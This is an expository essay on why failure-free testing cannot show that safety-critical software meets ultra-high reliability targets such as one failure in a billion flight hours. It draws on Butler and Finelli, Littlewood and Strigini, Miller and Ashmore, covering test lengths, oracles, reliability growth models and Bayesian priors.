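# Why testing alone cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability

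## What does a failure rate of one in a billion per hour mean?

Some machines must almost never fail. The usual example is an airliner's flight controls, for which engineers quote a figure of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A failure rate below about 10^-7, or one in ten million, per hour is called ultra-high reliability. Engineers have good methods for predicting how often physical parts will wear out or break. Their methods for predicting failures caused by design mistakes are much weaker, and all software failures come from design mistakes.

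A system with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour runs for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it fails. A test of any practical length will therefore almost always finish without a failure, even if the system's actual failure rate is a thousand times higher than its target. A test without failures therefore cannot show that the system meets its target.

Two papers contain the classic statement of this. Butler and Finelli worked it out at NASA's Langley Research Center, with flight control in mind, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether other kinds of evidence could compensate for the limits of testing. Both papers leave open the possibility that such a system can be built. Littlewood and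 Strigini distinguish achieving a level of reliability from having justified confidence in it, and their claim is about confidence. A team might build a reliable enough system but not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

### How a program can fail at random

It is natural to give failure rates to bearings and circuits because bearings wear and circuits burn out. A program's defects, by contrast, are present from the first day, and the same input in the same internal state always produces the same output. Butler and Finelli grant that software, taken by itself, is simply correct or incorrect, and that in this sense its reliability is meaningless.

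A failure rate is meaningful for software because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. Suppose a flight control program mishandles one rare combination of airspeed, flap setting and sensor dropout. It will do so every time, but nobody can predict when weather and crew will next produce that combination, so the failures appear random to the crew. Engineers often call such failures "systematic", in contrast to the "random" failures of hardware. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the contrast misleading, because "systematic" describes only how a defect turns into a failure. When the triggering input will next occur is as uncertain as when a bearing will seize, so both need to be described with probabilities.

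A fault is a defect in a design or program that some input or circumstance can expose. A failure is an event in which the running system does something it must not do. One fault can cause many failures, or none in the lifetime of the product. In figures that E. N. Adams drew from problem reports on large IBM systems, reprinted by Littlewood, roughly a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running, or about 2 × 10^-8 times per hour. If the resulting failure were catastrophic, one such fault would put an airliner system at about twenty times its limit.

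The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in real use. A failure rate depends on both the program and its operational profile, so a new profile can change the rate even if the code stays the same. Littlewood gives the example of an operating system that crashes often at one site and seldom at another. He adds that engineers had no method for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in a different one. A test therefore represents real use only if the testers draw its inputs in the same proportions as the system will meet in service.

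For a system that works continuously, such as a flight control computer, the natural measure is the failure rate, λ, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A reactor shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so its natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a pfd of 10^-3, or one failure in a thousand demands. The choice of unit is sometimes a matter of judgment. Flight control failures are most likely to threaten safety at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

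Last, every test needs a test oracle, which decides whether the outcome was correct. The oracle may be a second program, a physical simulation or a person with a specification. Butler and Finelli point out that this checking often takes far longer than the program takes to compute its answer.

### The constant-rate model

The standard model turns a chance of failure per input into a chance per hour. Let p be the probability that the program fails on any one input, and let K be the number of inputs it receives per hour. The probability that it handles every input correctly for t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is tiny and Kt is large, this is very nearly

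P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−λt), with λ = Kp.

Butler and Finelli say real-time systems usually run at ten to a hundred cycles a second. At ten cycles a second, K is 36,000 inputs per hour, so a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour allows about one failure in 36 trillion inputs.

For short periods exp(−λt) is close to 1 − λt, so a system with λ = 10^-9 has about a one in a billion chance of failing in the next hour and a one in a hundred million chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. This approximation is poor over long periods. The system's mean time to failure is a billion hours, but its probability of surviving that long is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. Under this model, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in its first.

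These results assume that p is constant and that successive inputs are independent draws from an unchanging profile, which may not be true of a real program. A control loop that reads its sensors ten times a second does not receive independent inputs, since each reading resembles the last. A fault may also corrupt the program's internal state without any visible effect until later. The results also assume that the program is not altered, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood would therefore conservatively treat a repaired program as a new one.

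Littlewood and Strigini argue that the constant-rate model suits safety work because only the first failure matters there, so complications such as one fault hiding another don't arise. Butler and Finelli argue that relaxing the model makes the tester's position worse. If p changes during a mission, the tester has to estimate it separately for each moment, with more testing for each. The constant rate is therefore a simplification that favours the tester, at least on that point, so an argument that testing fails even under this model does not depend on the model being exactly right.

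### Chance in the world and uncertainty about the rate

The exponential formula gives the probability of failure by any given time if λ is known. But λ is itself uncertain and cannot be determined just by inspecting the program. These two uncertainties are easy to confuse because both are expressed as probabilities.

Two programs can be equally likely to fail in a single hour but differ over the life of a fleet. In a hypothetical example, program A is known to have a failure rate of exactly 10^-7 per hour. Program B has a 0.99 probability of having no dangerous fault and a 0.01 probability of having a fault that causes failures at 10^-5 per hour. For a single hour of flight, the probability of failure is the same for both, since 0.01 × 10^-5 is also 10^-7. Over 100 million hours of fleet flying, program A will fail about ten times and is almost certain to fail at least once. Program B will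 very probably never fail, but if the fault exists, it exists in every aircraft and will cause about a thousand failures unless somebody grounds the fleet. Flying more aircraft averages out the chance variation in program A's failures, but not the uncertainty about whether program B has the fault, because all the copies share one design.

A requirement of 10^-9 per hour is a limit on the failure rate, λ. A claim to have met it must also state how strongly the evidence supports it, as in "we are 99 per cent sure that λ is below 10^-9". Classical statisticians treat λ as fixed and ask how often a test procedure would mislead them. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach, which gives λ a probability distribution that expresses an observer's belief and changes as test results come in. They report that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten at these levels, unless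 the Bayesian starts with extremely strong beliefs.

### Where the figure of 10^-9 comes from

The billion-hour figure came from a rough division. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance, called advisory circulars, on how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The current one, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has an appendix on the history of its numbers, which starts with Concorde.

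In the 1960s, on this account, the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in ten million hours. At first it set no separate figure for any one catastrophic failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft, brought about by one or more failures or errors, that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. It set only a ceiling of 10^-7 on all of them together. Adding up every hazard on a real aircraft turned out to be onerous, so the authority assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

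10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the intent of the British scheme in *System Design Analysis* (1982). Littlewood and Strigini cite its successor, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A, *System Design and Analysis* (1988). That circular says a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type, with a probability on the order of 10^-9 or less per flight hour. The 2024 edition cancelled that circular but kept the figure. It interprets "on the order of" to mean that, for conditions this rare, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit.

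The figure is approximate, since each step in deriving it uses a round number and the hundred conditions were assumed for convenience. The FAA says the value is not a goal for accident rates, and that a calculation meeting it is not sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur. A separate rule forbids any single failure, however improbable, from causing a catastrophe. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because the safety achieved with them in service, in combination with these other rules, has remained acceptable. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators also planned to apply 10^-9 to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

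Littlewood and Strigini show why such a low rate is not an absurd requirement. If one system has a catastrophic failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. This implies that each aircraft flies 100,000 hours, or about nine hours a day, and that the fleet flies 100 million hours. At 10^-9 per hour, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 0.095. At 10^-7 per hour, the expected number would be ten. Littlewood and Strigini judge a probability of 0.1 not unreasonable, since the system is likely to be one of many critical ones on board. It might even be too lenient, because if a hundred catastrophic failure conditions each occurred at exactly 10^-9 per hour, the expected number of catastrophes would again be ten.

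Littlewood and Strigini also list a requirement for a planned American air traffic control system, in which one of the key computers could be unavailable for no more than 10^-7 of the time, or 3 seconds a year. This limits total downtime but not how it is distributed, and they suspect that frequent short outages are more dangerous than rare long ones. Another requirement was that a safety-critical processor for urban trains have a failure probability below 10^-12 per hour, or one failure in about 114 million years. Seven years later, Littlewood described that figure only as one that people had mentioned for some railway applications.

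### Whether the figure covers software

Littlewood and Strigini note in brackets that the aircraft requirement excludes software faults, and the FAA documents confirm this. For hardware, an engineer can calculate a probability near 10^-9 without waiting a billion hours, by combining the failure rates of components from service records. For example, if two independent channels each have a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is about 10^-9.

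No comparable table of rates exists for the mistakes left in a program. In 1988 the FAA therefore said its methods were not directly applicable to software, because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development and test. The 2024 edition has no such blanket statement, but the result is similar. The FAA now counts errors, meaning mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, among the possible causes of a failure condition. However, it reserves numerical probabilities for hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex systems it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes, instead of a measured rate.

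Littlewood and Strigini object that if 10^-9 came from a risk analysis, it would have to cover failures from every cause, including design. The history supports them. The British authority started from the rate at which aircraft crash and allotted a share to their systems, and a crash counts towards that rate whether hardware or software caused it. The FAA could answer that it never offered the number as a forecast of accidents. There is also precedent for leaving design mistakes out. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that certifiers traditionally did so in hardware calculations, and that this was sometimes reasonable, when a design was simple enough for people to argue plausibly that it was almost certainly correct. Complex software does not allow that argument, and according to Littlewood the only direct way to find its failure rate is to watch it run under operational conditions.

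## How much testing would it take to show it?

Suppose a test team draws inputs from the operational profile, checks every output and sees no failure in t hours. No test of that length can have a better result, so the length of a failure-free test limits what testing can show.

A program with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability exp(−λt). If λ were high, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. The team chooses a small probability, α, and rejects every rate that would have made a clean run less likely than α. The boundary lies where exp(−λt) = α, which gives

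t = ln(1/α) / λ.

The value of ln(1/α) is about 3.0 for 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05) and about 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence (α = 0.01). Claiming a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour with 95 per cent confidence therefore requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

| Claimed failure rate, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | The same in years | Years for 99% confidence |
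|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 | 53 |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,420 | 5,250 |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342,000 | 525,000 |

Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing. Raising the confidence level takes much less extra testing. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, derived the same bound for separate test cases and extended it to 99.999 per cent confidence, where the multiplier is 11.5, less than four times its value at 95 per cent. At 50 per cent confidence the multiplier falls to 0.69, but the test still lasts 79,000 years.

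The confidence level describes the testing procedure. A team that applied the 95 per cent rule to many programs, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, would wrongly approve one in twenty. Miller thought it sounded strange to say that we are 99 per cent confident a particular program is good.

Miller wrote his report for NASA's Langley Research Center, where Finelli was the technical monitor. Two years later, Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990) discussed the problem of testing such programs in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, where Littlewood and Strigini later published their paper. Butler and Finelli (1991) presented a first version of their argument at a conference, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. All of them wrote within about five years, as airliners and reactors were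 coming to depend on software.

### Passing the test, and what a failure costs

A program that only just meets its target, with a true failure rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour, has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3 billion hours. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it needs a rate of about 3.5 × 10^-11, which is 28 times better than the claim the test is meant to support. Miller makes the same point about the longer test for 99 per cent confidence.

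Failures during the test lengthen it. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, give the general rule. The tester looks for the rate at which the chance of seeing r failures or fewer would be α. With one failure, the condition at 95 per cent is

exp(−λt) × (1 + λt) = 0.05,

which gives t = 4.7/λ. With two failures, the bracket gains a term (λt)²/2, and t = 6.3/λ. For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the test grows from 342,000 years to about 540,000 with one failure and 720,000 with two.

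The same pattern holds at reliability levels that a team can reach. Strigini and Littlewood work out how many demands it takes to be 99 per cent sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 10^-3, if the tester starts with no opinion about that probability. The tester needs 4,602 demands if none fails, 6,635 if one fails, 8,402 if two fail and 18,778 if nine fail. Each failure adds a modest number of demands, which a team with a good simulator could run.

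These figures assume that the team leaves the program unchanged after a failure, which nobody would do if the failure could kill people. Miller expects developers to repair any bug they find and, like Littlewood, proposes treating the repaired program as a new one. Each test then either runs to the end without a failure or stops at the first failure and starts again from zero.

### Running many copies at once

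Hardware engineers shorten such tests by running many copies side by side, a method they call life testing. Butler and Finelli applied the standard formulas for it to a system whose probability of failure must be 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour and corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Each test runs n copies until r failures have occurred, which takes on average r/n times the mean time to failure. The results for r = 1 are as follows.

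| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli say that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies. Even the 114 years of testing in the last row would provide very little evidence, because a failure rate can hardly be estimated from one failure. If the tester allows only a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a system that meets the target, a test that stops at the first failure will approve a system with ten times the target failure rate more than half the time.

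Butler and Finelli therefore also designed a test that can tell the two systems apart. It keeps the 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good system and allows about a 1 per cent risk of accepting one that is ten times worse. The test runs until the third failure, which would take 10,000 copies 342 years on average. It can end earlier, because a system passes once its copies have together run 8.2 billion hours with fewer than three failures. For 10,000 copies, that takes 93 years.

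Testers can easily run many copies of a program at once, but ten thousand separate hours of testing are not always equivalent to ten thousand consecutive ones. Strigini and Littlewood describe a satellite on which chance failures early in a mission determine the commands it receives for the rest of that mission. Testing one such mission, however long, will not show how the software would handle the commands it would receive in others. Conversely, a million one-hour runs will never reveal a fault that corrupts memory only after weeks of continuous running.

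### Testing faster than real time

A test bench doesn't have to wait for the next input to arrive. Let R be the time it takes to test one input, K the number of inputs the system receives per hour in service, and P the permitted probability of failure in a mission of t hours. Butler and Finelli show that the average test time until the first failure is

D = R × K × t / P.

A system that receives few inputs has few chances to fail in a mission, so it can fail on a larger fraction of inputs and still meet the target, and the tester needs fewer test inputs. Butler and Finelli keep R at a tenth of a second and the target failure probability at 10^-9 per ten-hour mission, and vary K.

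| Inputs in service | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Testing can therefore support an ultra-high reliability claim for some systems. If a system has to make one decision a day and a test bench can try one in a tenth of a second, a system that only just met the target would first fail after 1.32 years of testing on average. Claiming the target with 95 per cent confidence takes three times as long without a failure, about four years.

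The formula helps little with flight control, where K is at least ten a second and the tester cannot change it. Butler and Finelli also doubt that R would stay at a tenth of a second for slow systems. Designers tend to use all the available computing power, so a system that responds less often usually does more computation for each response. Butler and Finelli therefore expect R to grow roughly in proportion as K shrinks, which would cancel the gain. They grant that testing can reach the ultra-high range for a slow system with a fast test bench, but add that such systems are usually not real-time systems.

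Hardware engineers can also speed up a test by making conditions harsher than in service. This depends on a known stress factor, such as load or heat, and on damage that grows smoothly with it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has neither. It fails on particular combinations of events, not because some quantity is too high. Testing inputs that a team suspects are difficult is still a good way to find bugs. But to estimate a failure rate from the results, the team must know how much the chosen inputs raised the chance of failure, and Strigini and Littlewood note that this is usually unknown.

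### What faster computers changed

The time per test case has fallen a great deal since 1991. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) described an automated test bench at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. On ordinary hardware, it ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service. Ashmore calculates that showing a failure probability of 10^-6 per test case with 99 per cent confidence requires 4.61 million tests. One core at that speed would finish them in about four hours.

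In some cases his team could do without statistics. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore calculates that a 32-core machine could try them all within a day. For a monitor that must shut something down in certain conditions, he suggests trying every input that meets those conditions, if there are only some millions of them. Such tests need no assumption about how often each input will occur.

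Ashmore wanted the number because engineers often enter an absurdly low failure rate for software in a system's fault tree, a diagram that combines the failures of parts into the failure of the whole. In his example, the software and a mechanical part that fails at a rate of 10^-2 back each other up, while a separate component that fails at 10^-5 can cause the accident alone. If the engineers put the software at 10^-31, the separate component looks like the main danger. If the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the software, the backed-up pair fails at 10^-4 and deserves attention first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for a decision like that.

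Ashmore did not claim that fast machines had solved the problem for real-time software, where testing is measured in hours of operation. For a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour, his 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, or about 526 years. He said that testing for millions of hours stretches plausibility.

For a small enough program, the length of the test no longer rules it out. At ten inputs a second, showing a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour with 95 per cent confidence takes about 108 trillion inputs without a failure. Ashmore's bench could run the program under test at around a million cases a second per core without checking its answers, so 100 cores would finish in under two weeks. With checking included, the rate falls to 320 a second per core, and 10,000 cores would need about a year. These estimates are optimistic because they treat every control cycle as a separate test of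 a small algorithm. A flight control program carries information from one cycle to the next, so it has to be tested on whole sequences. But if a simulator could fly complete flights a thousand times faster than real time, 342 of them would log the 3 billion hours needed in a year.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisited their argument after twenty years. They wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test harness and the oracle can be fully trusted. The test harness is the equipment and software that feeds the program its inputs and simulates its surroundings. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit they had never named, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10^-4 or 10^-5. How far testing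 can go depends on the system and the testing budget.

### The oracle and the harness

On Ashmore's bench, the drop from a million cases a second to 320 means that the oracle took more than 99.9 per cent of the time. His oracle was an executable version of a formal specification, so it was slow but thorough. Strigini and Littlewood list quicker checks, such as running the output through an inverse calculation to see whether it gives back the input, comparing it with the output of an earlier system, or checking that it lies in a plausible range. Most of these let some wrong answers through.

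Strigini and Littlewood call the probability that an oracle flags a run that really was a failure its coverage, written O. A program that fails at rate λ then appears to fail at rate Oλ, and the failure-free test time becomes

t = ln(1/α) / (Oλ).

An oracle that detects 90 per cent of failures lengthens the test by only 11 per cent, but that share is hard to know. If a program fails at 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times too often, and the oracle detects only one in a thousand of its failures, the program has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3-billion-hour test. A program that fails at 10^-9 per hour has the same chance with a perfect oracle. If the oracle detected a much smaller share, the bad program would probably pass.

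Coverage is also unlikely to be the same for every fault. If the people who wrote the oracle and the program misread a requirement in the same way, the oracle will approve every resulting failure, and no amount of testing with it will expose the mistake. Ashmore sets aside the case in which the requirements themselves are wrong, but anyone claiming one failure in a billion hours has to account for it, because even a small chance of such a mistake could matter more than anything the test measures.

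The harness raises similar doubts because it must behave like the aircraft, sensors and processor that the program will meet in service. Testers also often add code to the program to watch its internal state, and Strigini and Littlewood warn that this can hide faults. The extra code may slow part of the program enough to prevent two operations from colliding. Extra variables may sit in memory between the program's own variables and absorb a harmful stray write. If the team removes these additions before delivery, it delivers a program that it has not tested. Strigini and Littlewood suggest leaving the checks in the delivered version where its speed allows, or running the versions with and without them side by side and investigating every difference.

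Last, the harness draws its inputs from an estimate of the operational profile, and that estimate has to be extremely accurate. Strigini and Littlewood observe that an error in the profile too small to matter for a claim of 10^-3 could invalidate a claim of 10^-6. A claim of 10^-9 leaves even less room for error. Suppose the testers overlook a situation that arises in one flying hour in a million, and the program has a 1 per cent chance of failing when it does. This adds 10^-8 per hour to the real failure rate, ten times the 10^-9 allowed, and the tests would not reveal it. Miller thought that billions of hours of testing would probably not work even if they were feasible, because nobody knows the inputs in the field precisely enough.

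Realistic testing is still useful. Strigini and Littlewood call it the only way to gain high confidence that a system is at least not badly unreliable. Their example is the synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The bug had a more than one in a hundred chance of appearing on any mission, so a few hundred realistic trials would very probably have caught it.

### Learning from the faults already fixed

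A failure-free test uses no data from before the last repair. Yet a program's developers usually have a long record of failures, each followed by a fix, and the intervals between failures tend to grow. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that predicts future reliability from such a record. Teams hope to use the trend to predict a very low failure rate without observing it.

Butler and Finelli tested this hope on data from Boeing. For *Software reliability* (1982), Nagel and Skrivan had run programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate each error's failure rate. The times between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, as the constant-rate model assumes. The rates varied widely between errors, which contradicted many of the growth models then in use. The early Jelinski-Moranda model, for example, assumed that all bugs in a program have the same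 rate. Nagel and Skrivan also found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as they corrected successive errors. A later NASA experiment on radar-tracking programs, *An experiment in software reliability*, showed the same approximate pattern.

One of the six Boeing programs, A1, went as follows. Its first version failed on 98 per cent of inputs, the second on 11 per cent and the third on 0.26 per cent. By the sixth version, the figure was 0.077 per cent. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

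ln(p) = 0.2358 − 1.415 i,

where p is the failure probability per input of version i. On this line each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of what it was.

They then extended the line until it reached the target. For the probability of failure to stay within 10^-9 per ten-hour mission at ten inputs a second, the program may fail on no more than 2.78 × 10^-15 of its inputs. The line first falls below that rate at the 24th version, so the team must find and remove 23 bugs. The 23rd bug would cause a failure on about one input in 10^14. At a tenth of a second per input, the team would wait 340,000 years on average for it to appear. Finding the 22 earlier bugs would add about a third to that time.

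The other five programs would need between 9 and 58 bugs removed, and the wait for the last one would range from tens of thousands of years to 680,000. This wait depends little on how fast a program improves. Until the last repair, the program by definition still has a failure rate above its target. If the rate is only slightly above, the next failure takes about as long to appear as it would in a direct test of the target rate. With the growth model, the wait is shorter than in a direct test only by the ratio of the program's failure rate just before the last repair to the target rate. For A1 this ratio is about 3.4, so the wait is 340,000 years instead of 1.14 million.

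The fit also looks optimistic, because A1's early repairs were far more effective than its later ones. From the third version to the sixth, each repair removed only about a third of the remaining failure probability. If that slower rate continued, the wait for the last bug would be between 760,000 and 1.14 million years.

Slower systems again take less time to test, but still too long. In their 1991 paper, Butler and Finelli assumed a system that handles one input a minute and a test bench that runs a thousand times faster than real operation. For a target of 10^-9 per hour, program A1 would need 17 repairs, and the wait for the last of them would be 42 years. For the other programs, the wait would be 19 to 66 years.

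All of these calculations assume that a line fitted to failure probabilities above one in two thousand holds down to one in 10^14. Miller gave reasons to doubt that any one curve would hold so widely. If two modules each follow the log-linear pattern, a system that combines them will in general not follow it, which counts against treating the pattern as universal. He also showed that models with different predictions can fit the same failure data about equally well. He simulated 100 units of time for a process with a constant rate of one failure every two units. A well-known growth model in which the rate steadily declines fitted the data about as well as the constant-rate model. For the next 100 units, the constant-rate model predicts 50 failures and the declining one about 27. That difference might not matter for planning maintenance, but it arose from extrapolating only to twice the length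 of the data, while Butler and Finelli had to extrapolate across more than ten orders of magnitude.

Reliability growth models have a good record at modest reliability levels. Miller cites a successful use at about one failure in 5,000 test cases, and Littlewood and Strigini report that developers can now often get accurate predictions and tell which ones to trust. They doubt the models only at very low failure rates.

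### Why the last faults take longest

Littlewood and Strigini illustrated the limit with failure data that John Musa had collected at Bell Labs from a command and control system. For successive points in the testing, they used a reliability growth model to estimate the program's mean time to failure, and compared it with the total time the program had run by then. Some of their results, in seconds of processor time, are below.

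| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After almost 21 hours of testing, the program's mean time to failure was about 18 minutes, so the test time was about 70 times the mean time to failure. If that ratio stopped rising, reaching a mean time to failure of a billion hours would take 70 billion hours of testing, or 8 million years. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their own work.

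Their explanation is that a program starts with many faults that differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Testers tend to find and remove the ones that cause failures most often first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. A third of Adams's IBM faults each appear about once in 5,000 years. A year of testing on one machine has a 0.02 per cent chance of exposing a particular one of these, and a year on a hundred machines has a 2 per cent chance. A test team could repair every fault it found and still leave nearly all of these rare ones in the program.

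Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better models would not solve the problem, because the record of failures contains too little information about faults that have hardly ever appeared. A prediction of ultra-high reliability from such a record would rest mostly on the model's assumptions.

Repairs add further uncertainty. Most growth models assume that every fix works, or that occasional bad ones average out over time. A model can easily allow for fixes that do nothing by adding a parameter for their probability. Fixes that create new faults are much harder to model, and Littlewood and Strigini found that hardly anyone had studied them. They consider this source of error impossible to ignore in safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. For example, a repair that removes a once-in-5,000-years fault could introduce one that appears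 every week.

After a repair, developers usually repeat the tests that the old version passed. Strigini and Littlewood note that, as statistical evidence, this is no better than running the same number of fresh tests from the operational profile. They think repeated tests are more useful for checking how well the developers understand the program. If the new version behaves differently anywhere the fix should not have changed it, they understand the program less well than they thought.

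Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Some nuclear industry assessors go further and, like Miller, treat the repaired program as new, ignoring its earlier failures and repairs. On that view, a team that finds and fixes its last bug after 300,000 years of testing still has 3/λ hours of testing to do.

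## Does a Bayesian calculation reduce the testing needed?

The calculations so far have treated the test as the only evidence about the program. Engineers usually also know who wrote the program, how carefully people checked it and how well the same team's earlier programs worked. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the test results, so an assessor who starts with good reasons for confidence might need a much shorter test. The reduction depends on how much confidence the assessor can justify before the test begins.

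### Updating a belief about the failure rate

The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure rate λ. After the test, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each value by the chance that a program with that failure rate would have produced the observed result. For a run of t0 hours without failure, that chance is exp(−λt0). Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the posterior.

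Suppose an assessor thinks a program fails either once in 1,000 hours or once in 100,000 hours, and considers the two equally likely. The probability of 5,000 hours of testing without a failure is 0.7 per cent at the higher rate and 95 per cent at the lower one, so after such a test the assessor is 99.3 per cent sure of the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead 10^-7 and 10^-9 per hour, the same result has a probability of more than 99.9 per cent at either rate, and the assessor's belief in the lower one rises only from 50 per cent to 50.01 per cent.

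Littlewood and Strigini did this calculation for a continuous range of failure rates λ. Their prior was a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ). The assessor chooses positive numbers a and b to express a belief about λ, and the average rate under that belief is a/b. If the program then fails r times in t0 hours, the posterior is a gamma distribution with a + r in place of a and b + t0 in place of b. The prior therefore has much the same effect as an earlier test in which the program failed a times in b hours.

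To predict the program's future, the assessor averages exp(−λt) over the posterior. After a clean run of t0 hours, this gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a.

### Starting with no opinion

Large values of a and b represent a lot of earlier data, so an assessor who wants the result to depend only on the test data might set both as close to zero as possible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this does not work when the test has no failures. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−λt0)/λ, and the area under that curve is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution.

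This prior gives equal weight to every tenfold band of rates. There are infinitely many bands below 1/t0, and a clean run rules out none of them. The assessor could get an answer by setting a lowest possible rate, but the answer would depend on the rate chosen. With a lowest rate of 10^-12 per hour, 1,000 clean hours would make the assessor 34 per cent confident that λ is below 10^-9. With a lowest rate of 10^-15, the assessor would be 51 per cent confident.

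Littlewood and Strigini therefore used a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally likely. The chance of surviving a further t hours after t0 clean hours is then

t0 / (t0 + t).

A program that has run for a year without failure has even odds of running for another year without failure. To have even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, it must already have run that long without one.

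The flat prior also reproduces the classical test lengths. The posterior probability that λ is below a limit L is 1 − exp(−Lt0), so 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10^-9 per hour still requires 3 billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, proved that the two approaches agree exactly for continuous running, even when some failures occur.

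Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. It gives 9 million times as much weight to rates between 10^-3 and 10^-2 as to all rates below 10^-9. But the gap between the testing needed and the testing that is feasible is too large for the choice of an "ignorant" prior to matter much. Under the flat prior, it takes 900 million clean hours of testing to give their fleet of 1,000 aircraft a 90 per cent chance of getting through its 100 million hours without the failure. This is less than a third of the 3 billion hours, but it is still about 100,000 years.

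### Starting with an informed opinion

Littlewood and Strigini then considered an observer who has a real opinion about the program before the test. The program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They looked for values of a and b that, after this test, would give the program a 50% chance of surviving another million hours.

One solution is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test, an observer with this prior gives the program a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, and the failure-free test adds about four percentage points. Another solution, a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, gives a 49.9 per cent chance before the test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer who believes in a million-hour system after only 1,000 hours of testing must have believed in it from the start.

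This is slightly too strong. After a clean test, the chance of surviving another million hours is the prior chance of both passing the test and surviving the million hours, divided by the prior chance of passing the test. Passing can therefore multiply the observer's confidence by no more than one over the prior chance of passing. This limit holds for any prior, not only a gamma distribution. The observer in the example gave the program a 92 per cent chance of passing, so the clean run multiplied the confidence by only 1.09.

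An observer could start out 25 per cent confident that the program would run for more than a century and become 50 per cent confident after it passed a 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks. But that observer must have given the program an even chance of failing the test. Few people would think this of a program that had already been through ordinary debugging. They would expect it to pass, so passing would tell them little.

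### Counting demands instead of hours

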